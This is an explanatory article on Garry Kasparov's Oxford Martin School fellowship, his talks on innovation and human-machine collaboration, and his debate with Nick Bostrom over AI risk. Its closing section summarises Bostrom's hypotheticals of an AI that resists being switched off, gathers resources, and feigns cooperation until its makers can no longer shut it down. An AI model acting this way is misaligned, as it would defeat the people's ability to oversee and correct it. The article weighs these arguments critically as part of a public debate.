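# Garry Kasparov's fellowship at the Oxford Martin School and his case for human-machine collaboration

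## What was Kasparov's Oxford fellowship, and when did it run?

In 2013, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, became a Senior Visiting Fellow of the Oxford Martin School, a research and policy unit of the University of Oxford. He made short visits to Oxford to give public talks and meet researchers. He still held the title while he was writing *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book on artificial intelligence, which argues that people working with machines can outdo either on their own. His talks are well documented, but there is almost no record of the terms of his appointment, and the year it ended is uncertain.

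Kasparov, born in Baku in 1963, became world champion in 1985 at 22, younger than any champion before him, and led the world rankings for about twenty years. He lost the title to Vladimir Kramnik in 2000. Outside chess he is best known for two matches against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. Each match had six games, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. People mostly remember the second match, and Kasparov told Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that he always wants to remind them there were two (Talks at Google, 2019).

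The year after the rematch he launched advanced chess, also called centaur chess, in which each player may consult a chess engine (a program that chooses moves) during the game. In the first such match, in León, Spain, in 1998, he drew 3–3 with the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. The engine calculates variations and catches blunders, while the player decides which lines to examine and which move to make. Later "freestyle" events let entrants use any mix of people and engines. Because both sides in advanced chess have an engine, a match can show which player uses it better, but not whether a player with an engine beats an engine alone. This matters for the claims Kasparov later based on the format.

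Kasparov retired from competitive chess in 2005, still ranked first, and entered Russian opposition politics, where he founded the United Civil Front movement. He also lectured to business audiences on strategy and decision-making, and in 2012 he became chairman of the Human Rights Foundation in New York. In June 2013, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2013) repeated a Moscow Times report that he would not return to Russia for fear of prosecution. He received the Oxford title that same year, though no source connects it to his exile.

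### The Oxford Martin School

James Martin, a British writer on computing, founded and endowed the Oxford Martin School in 2005. The economist Ian Goldin was its founding director and held the post throughout Kasparov's known dealings with it up to 2015. The school funds fixed-term research teams within the university to work on problems that it considers global in scale and that ordinary funders tend to pass over because they fall between disciplines. According to *Ideas into Action*, the school's report on its first ten years, it had funded 45 teams and brought together more than 500 academics. One of those teams was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group on large-scale risks, which the school funded between 2005 and 2012.

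The Oxford Martin School did public engagement as well as research, so Kasparov, a famous chess player with views on technology but no academic post, was not an unusual guest. A brochure from about 2015, *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, describes a small central staff whose tasks included public engagement and carrying ideas to "influential audiences". The school held more than 180 talks and discussions in its first decade, and its report lists Kasparov among the best-known speakers, alongside Al Gore, Elon Musk and Amartya Sen.

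### Talks and visits, 2012 to 2017

Kasparov's first recorded appearance for the school was on 9 November 2012, before he had any title there. He took part in a debate at the Oxford Union, the student debating society, which co-hosted the event. According to the Oxford Martin School's event notice, *The Innovation Enigma* (2012), the question was whether the growth crisis of the time resulted from decades of technological stagnation in a risk-averse society. Kasparov and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, debated against Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of the Ubuntu software project, and Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and chess grandmaster.

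Kasparov returned within four months, this time as the only billed speaker. On 28 February 2013 he lectured at the university's Examination Schools on the High Street. The Oxford Martin School announced the lecture in a notice of the same title, *Reviving the Spirit of Innovation* (2013), which described him as "world chess champion, writer and political activist" and did not mention a fellowship. The university's recording, which Oxford Podcasts lists under the misspelt name *Gary Kasparov*, also credits Goldin.

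Cherwell did not either, in its profile of Kasparov published on 7 June 2013. Its interviewer wrote that Kasparov had visited the school to meet academics and students, and that the issue of economic stagnation had drawn him to Oxford. The profile doesn't give a date for the visit. Its account of his talk fits the subject of the February lecture, so the interview may date from that trip.

Kasparov was a Senior Visiting Fellow by 5 December 2013, when he spoke at the Oxford Martin School on "Human + machine: intuition and calculation in a new era of decision-making". The date and place come from an events listing, interestingtalks.in's *An evening with Garry Kasparov* (2013). Both the listing and the account the school published afterwards give him that title.

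Kasparov's own website lists the same visit on 1 December, from ten to eleven in the morning. That was a Sunday, and the hour doesn't fit an evening lecture, so the date is probably accurate only to the month. The page, *Kasparov at Oxford Martin School* (2013), also reproduces his Twitter posts about the trip, which describe three days of workshops, meetings with computer scientists and students, and a tour of a quantum physics laboratory on the last day. In the posts he also wrote, "I am now a Senior Visiting Fellow".

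On 11 February 2015, Kasparov returned to the Examination Schools to give a lecture. The Oxford Martin School's notice for it, *The limits of human performance and artificial intelligence* (2015), again gives his title in its first line. The lecture was fully booked in advance, and the school put the recording online two weeks after the event.

The next Oxford date is 15 September 2016, when Kasparov gave the keynote at a conference on social robotics and AI, under the heading "Shaping the 21st century. How intelligent machines liberate human creativity". His website has two entries for it. *Social Robotics* (2016) describes the conference as the first of its name and gives the University of Oxford as its host, but doesn't name a building or department. *Social Robotics and A.I* (2016) mentions the fellowship in a biographical note and adds that he was working on a new book about AI. In the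 trade press, HR magazine's *AI and robotics an opportunity as well as a challenge* covers what was evidently the same conference and calls him a "visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin School". The other speakers it quotes are an executive from an IT services company and a lecturer in business psychology from University College London. None of these accounts identifies the school as an organiser.

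*Deep Thinking* followed in May 2017.

### Dating the appointment

The fellowship began in 2013. Kasparov's site lists *Named Senior Visiting Fellow, Oxford Martin School* (2013) under that year, with the film of the December talk. The school mentioned no title in February, which puts the start after the 28th of that month, and the December events put it no later than 5 December. Cherwell didn't mention the fellowship in June, which might narrow the start to the second half of the year, but a student profile could easily have left an honour out. Kasparov's use of "now" in December suggests that the news was fresh. Biographical notes tend to mention 2016 and 2017 alongside the fellowship, but those are the years when he was writing and publishing the book, and by then he had held the title for about three years.

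The university's calendar of talks shows no event with Kasparov at the school in 2016 or 2017. OxTalks' *Oxford Martin School* lists lectures on vaccines, inequality, driverless cars and the deep sea in those two years, but none with Kasparov as a speaker. However, it includes only events for which someone entered the school as host or organiser, and it omits his 2015 lecture because both fields were left blank. OxTalks' *Garry Kasparov*, the calendar's page for him as a speaker, is a better check, and it lists only the 2015 lecture, entered twice. Oxford Podcasts' *Garry Kasparov* has recordings of the 2012 debate and the 2015 lecture and nothing later, but it also lacks the December 2013 talk, so the university's recordings are incomplete too.

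Kasparov's book tour also makes a public event at the school in either year look unlikely, though an unrecorded private visit remains possible. *“Deep Thinking” British tour* (2017), a summary posted on his site on 6 June 2017, lists appearances at the Hay festival with Stephen Fry, at Google with Hassabis, and at the British Library and the Emmanuel Centre in London, as well as interviews for the BBC and Channel 4 News. It doesn't mention Oxford. The school did host authors with new books that year, including the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who spoke on the subject of his latest at the Sheldonian Theatre one evening in January. A book on people and intelligent machines by one of the school's own fellows would have been an obvious choice.

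### What the title involved

The fellowship appears to have involved visits to Oxford of a few days at a time. Only the December 2013 visit has a programme on record. It combined a public lecture with workshops for the school's academics on sponsoring innovation and risk, and on what people and machines might do together. Kasparov gave another public lecture in 2015, but it isn't known whether workshops accompanied it.

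The school had no formal scheme for visiting fellows when it appointed Kasparov. According to *Ideas into Action*, it set up its Visiting Fellows Programme only in late 2014, when he had held the title for about a year. Under that programme, research teams invite visitors from business, government or universities, and the visits are meant to influence the teams' research. Later fellows fit this description. In February 2018, for instance, visiting fellow Colin Bennett spoke about drug discovery alongside three members of the school's programme on affordable medicines.

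Kasparov's position seems to have been looser. The ten-year report ends with a long list of past and current members of the school's institutes and programmes, including visiting fellows, and his name isn't there. The simplest explanation is that he was attached to the school as a whole, perhaps at Goldin's invitation, and not to any one team. This is an inference. The list covers programme members, so it wouldn't be expected to include someone tied to the director's office. His absence is still evidence against his having belonged to a research group, as a phrase in some of his biographies suggests he did. Hachette Speakers Bureau's *Garry Kasparov*, for example, describes him as "working in cooperation with the Future of Humanity Institute" at the school. The agency was promoting him as a speaker, and the phrase could mean anything from joint research to a few conversations.

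No public document states how long the fellowship lasted, whether it came up for renewal, what Kasparov had to do in return, or whether the school paid him a fee or only his expenses. Nor is there a published letter of appointment or a dated announcement. These gaps are not unusual for a visiting title at a British university, which is often a courtesy that both sides find useful, but little can be inferred from the title "fellow" about how much work he did there.

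### When it ended

The university's latest dated use of the title is from 18 August 2015, when Oxford Podcasts released the recording of the February lecture. The title still appears beside his name on OxTalks, but only on the page for that lecture, which nobody would have had reason to update. Later uses of the title all come from Kasparov's side or from organisations that invited him, and biographical notes like these are usually copied from one event to the next.

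His own site listed the title in September 2016, and in 2017 re:publica's *Garry Kasparov*, a speaker's page for a Berlin conference on digital society, called him a "Visiting Fellow" whose Oxford lectures dealt with human-machine collaboration. These suggest that he kept the fellowship until about the time *Deep Thinking* came out. SNF Nostos' *Garry Kasparov*, a 2021 note from a Stavros Niarchos Foundation festival in Athens, is weak evidence that he still held it that year. It lists him as a Senior Visiting Fellow, but it also calls *Deep Thinking* his "next book" and gives May 2017 as its publication date, so the text was written before then and never updated.

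Carnegie Council's undated *Garry Kasparov* lists the fellowship title, but Alliance for Decision Education's *Garry Kasparov*, also undated, omits it from his affiliations. The second note must be later than *Deep Thinking*, because it includes the book among his publications. The fellowship may have lapsed by then, or he may no longer have thought it worth mentioning. No school page found so far gives an end date. The school's former profile of him, to which his website still links, is the document most likely to settle the matter.

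## What did Kasparov argue in his Oxford talks?

Kasparov gave five talks on technology in Oxford between 2012 and 2016. In the first two he argued that innovation had slowed because rich societies had become afraid of risk. From December 2013 his main subject was how people and intelligent machines should divide the work of thinking, though he continued to criticize the fear of risk. The school put recordings of the first four talks online, but nobody appears to have published a transcript of any of them, and the written accounts are uneven. The fullest account of the 2012 debate comes from one of Kasparov's opponents. The only written accounts of the 2016 keynote are one press report and the publicity text on Kasparov's own site.

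### The stagnation thesis

The 2012 debate was about the stagnation thesis, the claim that major technological progress has slowed since about the 1970s because societies avoid risk. Kasparov and Thiel were planning a book on the thesis and summarised it in a Financial Times article around the time of the debate. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes the main passage, in which they concede real progress in information technology up to the 2000s but say that it hid relative stagnation in energy, transport, space, materials, agriculture and medicine. They could therefore accept the obvious counterexample, that computers had improved enormously, and still argue that most of what people physically depend on had not.

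In the debate itself, Kasparov also played down computing. In a column the following month, *Innovation crisis or financial crisis?*, Rogoff (2012) recalled that Kasparov had asked what products like the iPhone 5 really add to our capabilities. Kasparov also argued that scientists had settled most of the science behind modern computing by the seventies. Thiel argued that if slow innovation lay behind the slump, loose monetary policy and heavy government spending were the wrong remedies and could do a lot of harm.

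According to the blog Otiose Chess Notes (2012), Thiel also suggested that financial bubbles had become more frequent, and he and Shuttleworth disagreed about living standards. *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, Dan Wang's collection of Thiel's remarks from other talks and essays, quotes him as saying that average American incomes rose 350% after inflation between 1932 and 1972, but only 22% in the next forty years. That is about 3.8% a year against 0.5%. Starting in 1932, close to the bottom of the Great Depression, exaggerates the contrast. Shuttleworth replied that Thiel's picture held for America, but that many people in Asia had become better off. This is a good answer about living standards but a weaker one about invention, because a poor country can grow quickly by adopting existing technology.

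Rogoff blamed the slump on the collapse of a worldwide credit boom. He and the economist Carmen Reinhart had studied centuries of financial crises, and he argued that unemployment, house prices and debt were behaving as they had after dozens of earlier crises. Recoveries from such crises are slow. In *Financial crisis or innovation crisis?*, a reply to both sides, the economist Heleen Mees gives Rogoff and Reinhart's estimate that growth afterwards runs about one percentage point below trend. Rogoff therefore didn't need a shortage of inventions to explain the slump, and he saw little sign of one. Most of the scientists he knew, in fields such as nanotechnology and neuroscience, thought they were changing the world as fast as anyone ever had, though scientists may not be the best judges of this. His concerns about innovation were monopolies and overlong patents.

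The two sides were partly explaining different things. The 2008 banking crisis can't have slowed progress in the 1970s, nor does a gradual loss of inventiveness explain why economies shrank so suddenly in one particular year. Rogoff nearly connected the two when he granted that excessive optimism about growth from globalisation and new technology may have fed the credit boom. If so, people had borrowed because they expected progress that didn't come, which is close to Thiel's view. Rogoff also accepted that the crisis would slow innovation for years, because it deprived small firms of credit, and many of the best ideas come from them.

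Mees thought the housing boom had caused the stagnation. When house prices rise, homeowners feel richer and spend more, much of it on goods and services that don't compete with imports. Those sectors then draw workers away from exporting industries, where technology tends to advance faster. She compared this with "Dutch disease", the decline of a country's industry after it starts exploiting a natural resource. Her main evidence was Germany, where real house prices had fallen over the previous decade and industry had done well. One country is weak evidence, and a recent housing boom can't explain a slowdown that began around 1970. But her explanation doesn't involve risk aversion, the part of the thesis Kasparov cared about most.

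His favourite evidence for risk aversion was air travel. Months before the debate he had said that planes had become more comfortable but slower since Concorde, the supersonic airliner, went out of service. A British blogger disputed this argument in *We were promised jetpacks* (From Arse to Elbow, 2012). Early jet travel served business passengers who would pay for speed, the blogger argued, but then email and video conferencing replaced many of their trips, while cheap holidays filled the planes with people who cared more about the fare, so airlines wanted planes with more seats and longer range. On this account, airlines gave up speed because few customers would pay for it, not because they had become averse to risk. The blogger also thought Kasparov was impatient. More than a century passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Stephenson's locomotive, so it was too soon to say what the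 computing of the 1970s would lead to.

### How to revive risk-taking

Kasparov used the example again in February 2013. *"Reviving the Spirit of Innovation" with Garry Kasparov* (2013), the Oxford Martin School's page for the recording, has an abstract that begins with the flying cars and cheap clean energy people had expected fifty years earlier. It adds that commercial air travel was slower in 2013 than in 1976. That comparison depends on Concorde, which entered service in 1976 and which few people ever flew in. Ordinary jets had not slowed down nearly as much.

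The talk, according to its abstract, was about why the culture retreated towards security and how to revive the spirit of innovation. Cherwell's profile, which probably dates from the same trip, has the best written record of Kasparov's answers. He said the retreat began in the late 1960s, but nobody noticed for two decades because the West was living off a huge stock of earlier inventions. The Soviet Union's collapse, he argued, then removed the threat that had made people in the free world willing to make sacrifices. He saw Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History*, which presented liberal democracy as the endpoint of political development, as a symptom of the new mood. He said public and private funders of science had also become cautious, paying for safe projects with regular milestones to report.

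If the retreat began in the late 1960s, it began at the height of the Cold War, during the Apollo programme that Kasparov held up as a model. The end of the Soviet threat may have made the retreat worse, or made it visible, as he said, but it can't have started it. That leaves the original loss of nerve largely unexplained.

His remedy was to fund people who want to take risks, and he expected many young people to volunteer once the money was available. He also told Cherwell that it was "about public pressure", and that Americans could land on Mars within the decade if the public wanted it. But he also said the public had come to prefer a safe and comfortable life, so it is unclear where that pressure would come from. He admitted that there was "no immediate solution".

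### Joining intuition to calculation

AI came up only briefly in the 2012 debate. Rogoff remarked that he struggled to tell a computer's chess games from a person's, so chess computers already passed the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. By December 2013, intelligent machines were Kasparov's main subject. According to the summary on interestingtalks.in, the next challenge of the digital age is to get the most out of machines without discarding the power of the human mind.

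The "intuition and calculation" of the title match the two halves of advanced chess. The engine calculates. A grandmaster can't work through every possible continuation, so he relies on a trained sense of which few moves deserve attention and which positions feel promising. Kasparov's idea was that other decisions might be divided in a similar way. He had been thinking about this since well before the fellowship. *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine*, a 2010 commentary from the Hannah Arendt Center, discussed his observations on how computers had changed the way people play.

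According to the Oxford Martin School's report of the visit (2013), Kasparov did not think humans had reached the limit of their abilities, and pointed to sixty years of steadily falling times in the 100 metres. He said people could do much better by training and analysing their own experience, and needed to combine "our creativity and imagination with the immense power of computers".

Kasparov had criticised incremental progress in February, so sprinting is an odd example for him to choose. Over those sixty years the men's world record fell from 10.2 seconds to 9.58, or about 6%, mostly by hundredths of a second at a time. This does suggest that people can keep improving at something they have practised for generations, but it isn't evidence about whether computers help them do so.

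Kasparov returned to his February themes, telling the audience to start asking "the big questions again" and to treat failure as a step towards success. He also considered whether the internet could transform democracy, but the school's report doesn't give his conclusion.

### Knowing when to decide

The 2015 lecture dealt more directly with the limits of machines. The fullest written account is *Garry Kasparov Looks At the Limits of Human Performance and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a post on the technology blog 33rd Square. It describes a conversation between Kasparov and David Ferrucci, who had led the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the Jeopardy! quiz show. The group at the meeting discussed whether intelligent machines would make more progress by analysing past information or by learning some rules and working out the rest. Kasparov answered that "one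 doesn't exclude the other".

He then made a claim that applies to both methods: "A perfect digital brain would not know when to decide". There is always another possibility to examine, so at some point someone has to stop and act. Kasparov considered this switch from analysing to deciding a very human matter. He also cited Ferrucci's remark that machines can ask questions but don't know which ones are important, and concluded from it that "only a human knows the why."

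Taken literally, the claim about deciding is wrong even for chess. Engines in tournaments play against a clock, and their programmers give them rules for how long to search before moving. Analysis is worth continuing as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time it takes, and a computer can apply that rule as well as a person can. Language models now vary how long they work on a problem before they answer, too.

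But someone has to decide how much an improvement is worth and how much harm the delay does. In chess the rules settle both. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has no such rules, so it has to choose its own goal before it can calculate anything. This is the more defensible version of Kasparov's point. He later said much the same himself, that games are closed systems in which people give the machine its target, and that what it learns there doesn't automatically carry over to open-ended problems. Ferrucci's remark fits too, because a question is important only in relation to some purpose, but the remark leaves open how well a machine could judge importance once people have told it the purpose.

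Kasparov said that a computer would always win at poker if the game were only about the odds, but that bluffing remained a human advantage. But bluffing is partly a matter of odds, and his example has not held up. Suppose a player bets B into a pot of P. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B, so calling and folding do equally well when the chance that the bet is a bluff is B/(P + 2B), or one third for a bet the size of the pot. In this simple case, a player who bluffs with one third of these bets gives the opponent no way to profit, and needs no insight into anyone's character to do it. In January 2017, less than two years after the lecture, a Carnegie Mellon University program called Libratus, which used strategies of this general kind, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em.

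The written record doesn't show whether Kasparov thought possible breakthroughs were worth the risk to privacy. According to the abstract the Oxford Martin School published with the recording, he would give his view on that question and discuss both those who fear new technology and those who see only its benefits. 33rd Square repeats this almost word for word and doesn't report what he concluded.

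The abstract also raised the possibility that technology could "even endanger the human race". Kasparov's response to such dangers became the title of the Oxford Martin School's report of the visit, *Humanity is mature enough and wise enough to fix unintended consequences* (2015). The school says this view was prominent in his lecture, where he also called himself an optimist, but it records no argument for it. The view is reasonable for harms that appear gradually and leave time for repair, as many have, but much less reassuring for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

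By 2015 Kasparov had added a new subject, but he still talked about risk aversion, which the school says was at the top of his agenda that week. In the workshops he said again that airliners were getting more comfortable and fuel-efficient but no faster. He also said that research budgets at major companies had been crashing for years and that formerly innovative firms were sitting on cash. He complained that young entrepreneurs now hoped to sell their companies to Apple or Google when they should be trying to outpace them. In the lecture he joked that a trip to Mars would be safer than Columbus's voyage across the Atlantic, since we at least know the distance to Mars.

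### Jobs and the fear of machines

The 2016 keynote was almost certainly not a University of Oxford event. Kasparov's page *Social Robotics* names the university as host, but Contact Centres' *World First conference on Artificial Intelligence*, published before the event, says that Oxford Brookes, a separate university in the same city, would host it in association with the Association for Business Psychology. The announcement has the right date and lists the IT company HCL as a commercial partner, and an HCL executive was one of the speakers. ExpertFile, a directory of academics, dates the announcement to 4 August 2016 and lists it under Nigel Crook, then head of computing at Oxford Brookes. A pre-event announcement that names the host is better evidence than a summary on a speaker's website, where "Oxford" could easily have become "Oxford University".

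The summary on Kasparov's site also repeats much of the advance abstract, so it is poor evidence of what he said on the day. The abstract, in *Social Robotics and A.I*, describes the "ultimate AI challenge" as keeping human intuition, moral judgement and creativity in the loop while getting the benefits of intelligent machines. It also says that technology has long been replacing human labour, and that people shouldn't panic if it now replaces mental work too.

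According to HR magazine, Kasparov accepted in the talk that people had "legitimate concerns" about AI, and mentioned Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but he feared that the alarm was making people forget what machines could help them do. "So will we be too scared to take on these grand challenges?" he asked. In 2012 he had blamed timidity for the lack of new technology, and now he saw the same timidity in people's reaction to AI.

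Kasparov argued that machines have replaced workers since the first one, which probably created jobs the next day because somebody had to fix it. He said every generation had been afraid of what was coming. He thought the fears seemed more pronounced this time because machines were "coming for the people with university degrees", who have more opportunity to make their worries public. He repeated the point in a later interview, City A.M.'s *20 years since Deep Blue*, where he described the people under threat as having "college degrees and Twitter accounts".

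Kasparov may well be right that graduates get more attention when they complain about automation than factory workers did, since factory workers had fewer chances to air their complaints in newspapers. But this explains only why the alarm gets attention, and the graduates could still be correct. The repair joke is no better as evidence. If a machine puts fifty people out of work and creates one job for a mechanic, that job is unlikely to go to one of the fifty.

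Kasparov is less optimistic about the timing in BBC News' *Kasparov*, where he says that technology "before it creates jobs kills them", and always has. This position is more careful than the one HR magazine reported, because it allows for a period when the old jobs have gone and the new ones don't yet exist.

### From chess to other work

Kasparov's best evidence that people would gain from AI was chess. "Computers in chess took away really boring calculation," he said in the keynote, "which then allowed humans to be more creative." He offered this as an example of what AI could do for human ingenuity in general, a generalization that depends on several assumptions.

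The first is that it describes chess correctly, which is only partly true. Engines took over much of the calculation in preparation and analysis. But the rules forbid engines during games, except in formats such as advanced chess, so players still do all the boring calculation themselves at the board. Whether players have become more creative is harder to measure. Rogoff, Kasparov's opponent in 2012, broadly agrees with him on this. Rogoff (2018), in *Why human chess still survives*, called that year's world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana strikingly creative, and argued that computers and databases had helped chess thrive by making it a truly universal sport. All twelve of the match's regular games were drawn, which suggests that creativity had not made the players easier to beat.

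Chess engines have been stronger than any human for years, but players still have careers because the public wants to watch people play and organisers keep the machines out. Most work has no such protection. A company that buys translations or tax returns wants the result, and if a machine produces it better and more cheaply, few customers will pay extra for a person to do it. Chess shows that people can keep enjoying and improving at an activity after machines surpass them, but it is much weaker evidence that employers will keep paying them for it.

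Kasparov's claim also holds only if people spend the time they save on more creative work and someone pays for that work. Kalyan Kumar, the HCL executive, agreed with him at the conference that machines would take over tasks, not whole jobs. He divided tasks into those for machines alone, those for people alone, and two kinds in which one helps the other. But he told HR magazine afterwards that employers would redeploy only workers with the right digital skills, and that in his company's experience even the best digital graduates needed at least another year of training.

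Kasparov's later statements make the process sound less like liberation. He told SiliconANGLE (2018) that machines would "force a lot of talent" out of well-paid "raw cognitive tasks" and into areas that had been less attractive. Some of these people would become what he called shepherds, expert operators who understand what a particular machine or group of algorithms needs. This work could be skilled and interesting, but he gave no reason to think there would be enough of it.

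One of his own examples reverses the division of labour in his keynote, in which machines do the dull calculation and people are free to think. He told the BBC that expert systems diagnose some conditions more accurately than people, and that they work best when paired with nurses, who can act on the diagnosis. Patients may be better off with this arrangement, but the machine takes over the diagnosis, which used to require a doctor's judgement, and the nurse carries out what follows.

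Rogoff is cautious about how far the chess experience applies to other fields. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Ken Rogoff on chess and AI* (2023), he says that AI has made chess more interesting "so far", and that progress elsewhere will probably come faster and last longer than people expect. He thinks the effects may be less harmful than many fear, but says he doesn't know which way it will go.

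## Which Oxford researchers did he deal with, and where did they disagree?

Kasparov met researchers at the Oxford Martin School, but accounts of his visits rarely name them. Goldin, the school's director, has the clearest connection to him among the university's academics, because the university credits them both on the recording of the February 2013 lecture. According to Kasparov's biographical notes, he also cooperated with FHI, Bostrom's institute, but no confirmation from FHI has been found. The disagreements are easier to trace, since Kasparov and the Oxford researchers all publicly stated their views on dangerous AI and on jobs.

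### The workshops

The best evidence that Kasparov dealt with Oxford researchers is a set of workshops in December 2013. Neither the Oxford Martin School's account nor Kasparov's posts in *Kasparov at Oxford Martin School* name any participants. The school says only that its own academics took part, while Kasparov mentions academics and students from "comp-sci, future tech, etc."

"Future tech" may refer to a particular group. In 2011 FHI secured money from the school for a new programme on the impacts of future technology. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, reports in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the programme brought in £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. It also produced a well-known study of automation by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. If Kasparov meant this programme, he could have met Bostrom's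 colleagues, Frey and Osborne in the same week. But he may have meant anyone who worked on future technology, and the "etc." suggests he was listing research groups loosely.

According to the school, one issue that came up during the visit was whether machines would ever be intelligent enough "to move forward without human assistance", which was close to FHI's main interest at the time. The school doesn't say who raised it or what anyone answered.

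Kasparov's later visits add little evidence of contact with Oxford researchers. The only person known to have talked with him in 2015 is Ferrucci, who had no Oxford post. For the 2016 conference, Contact Centres lists Nigel Crook of Oxford Brookes, who was to speak on human-robot collaboration, and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who was to speak on governing AI in business, but nobody from FHI.

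### The claimed cooperation with FHI

Several notes about Kasparov mention his cooperation with FHI, but such notes are freely copied, and the claim probably has a single origin on his side. The September 2016 note in *Social Robotics and A.I* says his next book would describe his "ongoing cooperation" with FHI. Hachette Speakers Bureau uses nearly the same phrase. So does a biography on the blog of VoicePlus, an Australian company, but it says the published book details the cooperation.

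Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and his chapters on its history and outreach don't mention Kasparov. They describe a multi-year project with the reinsurance company Amlin that produced a method for scoring systemic risk. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, names Hassabis and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, as visitors in the mid-2010s, but not Kasparov. A history of a nineteen-year-old institute will leave out many visitors, so these omissions are weak evidence that he never went. They are stronger evidence against a lasting collaboration, which would normally produce a paper or a named project.

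Some conversations probably took place anyway. The school supplied about 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, and the title page of *Superintelligence* (2014) lists Bostrom as a professor at the school and director of FHI. Kasparov wouldn't have needed a separate introduction to meet him.

In its description of *Deep Thinking*, Hachette New Zealand presents Kasparov as taking part in "an urgent debate with philosophers worried about human values", which suggests an argument more than a partnership. The publisher doesn't name Bostrom's group, but the group fits that description well.

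### Bostrom's argument

In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. He circulated an early manuscript at an FHI conference in January 2011, and *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year after Kasparov's workshops. It is about an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks.

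Bostrom first argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at finding ways to achieve something. A chess engine, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search would look for the best way to lose, and a stronger engine would lose faster. The thesis is only that a very intelligent system could have a harmful or pointless goal, not that it probably will.

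The next step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different goals share some reasons for action. More money, energy and computing power help with nearly any task. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so one that understands this has a reason to prevent it, even without a fear of death. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI with the job of increasing a paperclip factory's output. If it can also improve itself, it ends up turning the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

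These reasons are dangerous only if the system has the power to act on them. Bostrom argues that an AI might improve so quickly that it gained a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Critics have good grounds to doubt that argument, because slower progress would let people learn from smaller failures, and rival systems might keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that early good behaviour may prove little, because a system that expected to be shut down for misbehaving would have a reason to cooperate until its makers could no longer shut it down.

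Bostrom concludes that people need to know how to control such a system before they build it. *Superintelligence* opens with a fable in which some sparrows look for an owl's egg so that they can raise an owl to help build their nests. One warns that they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others ignore him. In a review essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as also favouring heavy regulation, perhaps with advanced work restricted to a small group of government-approved researchers.

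### Kasparov's reply

Kasparov set out his position in an April 2017 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). He said that while he was writing *Deep Thinking*, many people believed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and other pessimists who thought AI would inevitably take over, so he took "the opposite side, the optimistic side". Musk had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and later gave money to FHI, so in opposing Musk, Kasparov was also disputing much of Bostrom's case.

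His main answer, which he gave to Cowen, was that AI was advancing, but not fast enough to threaten people. In December 2016 he had told the author Sam Harris that worrying about killer AI was "like worrying about overcrowding on Mars" (Friedel, 2016, *Kasparov on the future of Artificial Intelligence*).

Overcrowding is a poor comparison because it builds up slowly, whereas Bostrom worries that control may have to work the first time. Even if superintelligence is far off, work on control can wait only if finding a reliable method would take less time than that, and Kasparov estimated neither. He could have argued that control would be easy or that people could correct early mistakes, but "not yet" doesn't establish either.

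His own account of chess also makes a slow and manageable transition look less likely. In *Deep Thinking* he describes a common pattern when people compete with machines: thousands of years of human dominance, then decades of weak competition, then "a few years of struggle for supremacy. Then, game over". If general intelligence followed this pattern, people would have only a few years between the first serious rivals and machines they couldn't match. Sandberg also notes that later surveys of AI researchers have typically found shorter and shorter estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

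Kasparov came closer to the question of goals in an interview about the book, Mols, *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, where he said, "Machines have instructions; humans have purpose." Bostrom can accept this, because the paperclip system has only instructions and causes disaster by carrying them out too well. Kasparov also said that he judges a machine's creativity by its results, however it gets them. By that standard, a machine that kept defeating attempts to switch it off would be dangerous whether or not it had a purpose in the human sense.

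In October 2017 he gave another answer, that even the smartest algorithms and robots "are tools" (Kasparov (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*). If they remain tools, Bostrom's second step never begins. Kasparov treats this as a fact about machines, but it is a choice about how to build them. Eric Drexler, one of Bostrom's colleagues at FHI, made a similar but more careful case in 2019. He proposed meeting the demand for advanced AI with many separate services, each doing a limited task, so that nobody would need to build a single agent with broad goals.

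Kasparov also argued that nobody gets to choose when or where technological progress stops. That would be a good reply to someone who wanted to halt all research. But FHI developed the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This only requires people to influence the order in which technologies arrive, which is a much weaker requirement than stopping them.

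Kasparov did not rule out disaster. When he spoke to Harris about films such as *The Terminator*, he said, "It could be, but it very much depends on us". He was much closer to Bostrom here than in his remark about Mars. They differed over what people should do, as Kasparov wanted new ideas and more ambition, while Bostrom wanted research on control. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable had ambition but had not done that research.

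Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an FHI research associate, reviewed *Deep Thinking* for the Wall Street Journal in *Grandmasters vs. Gigabytes* (Hanson, 2017). He praised Kasparov's honesty about himself and tended to agree that people shouldn't slow the machines down, but he found Kasparov's claims about the future "more preached than argued". He thought Kasparov generalised too readily from the computers that had beaten him to all computers, including future ones.

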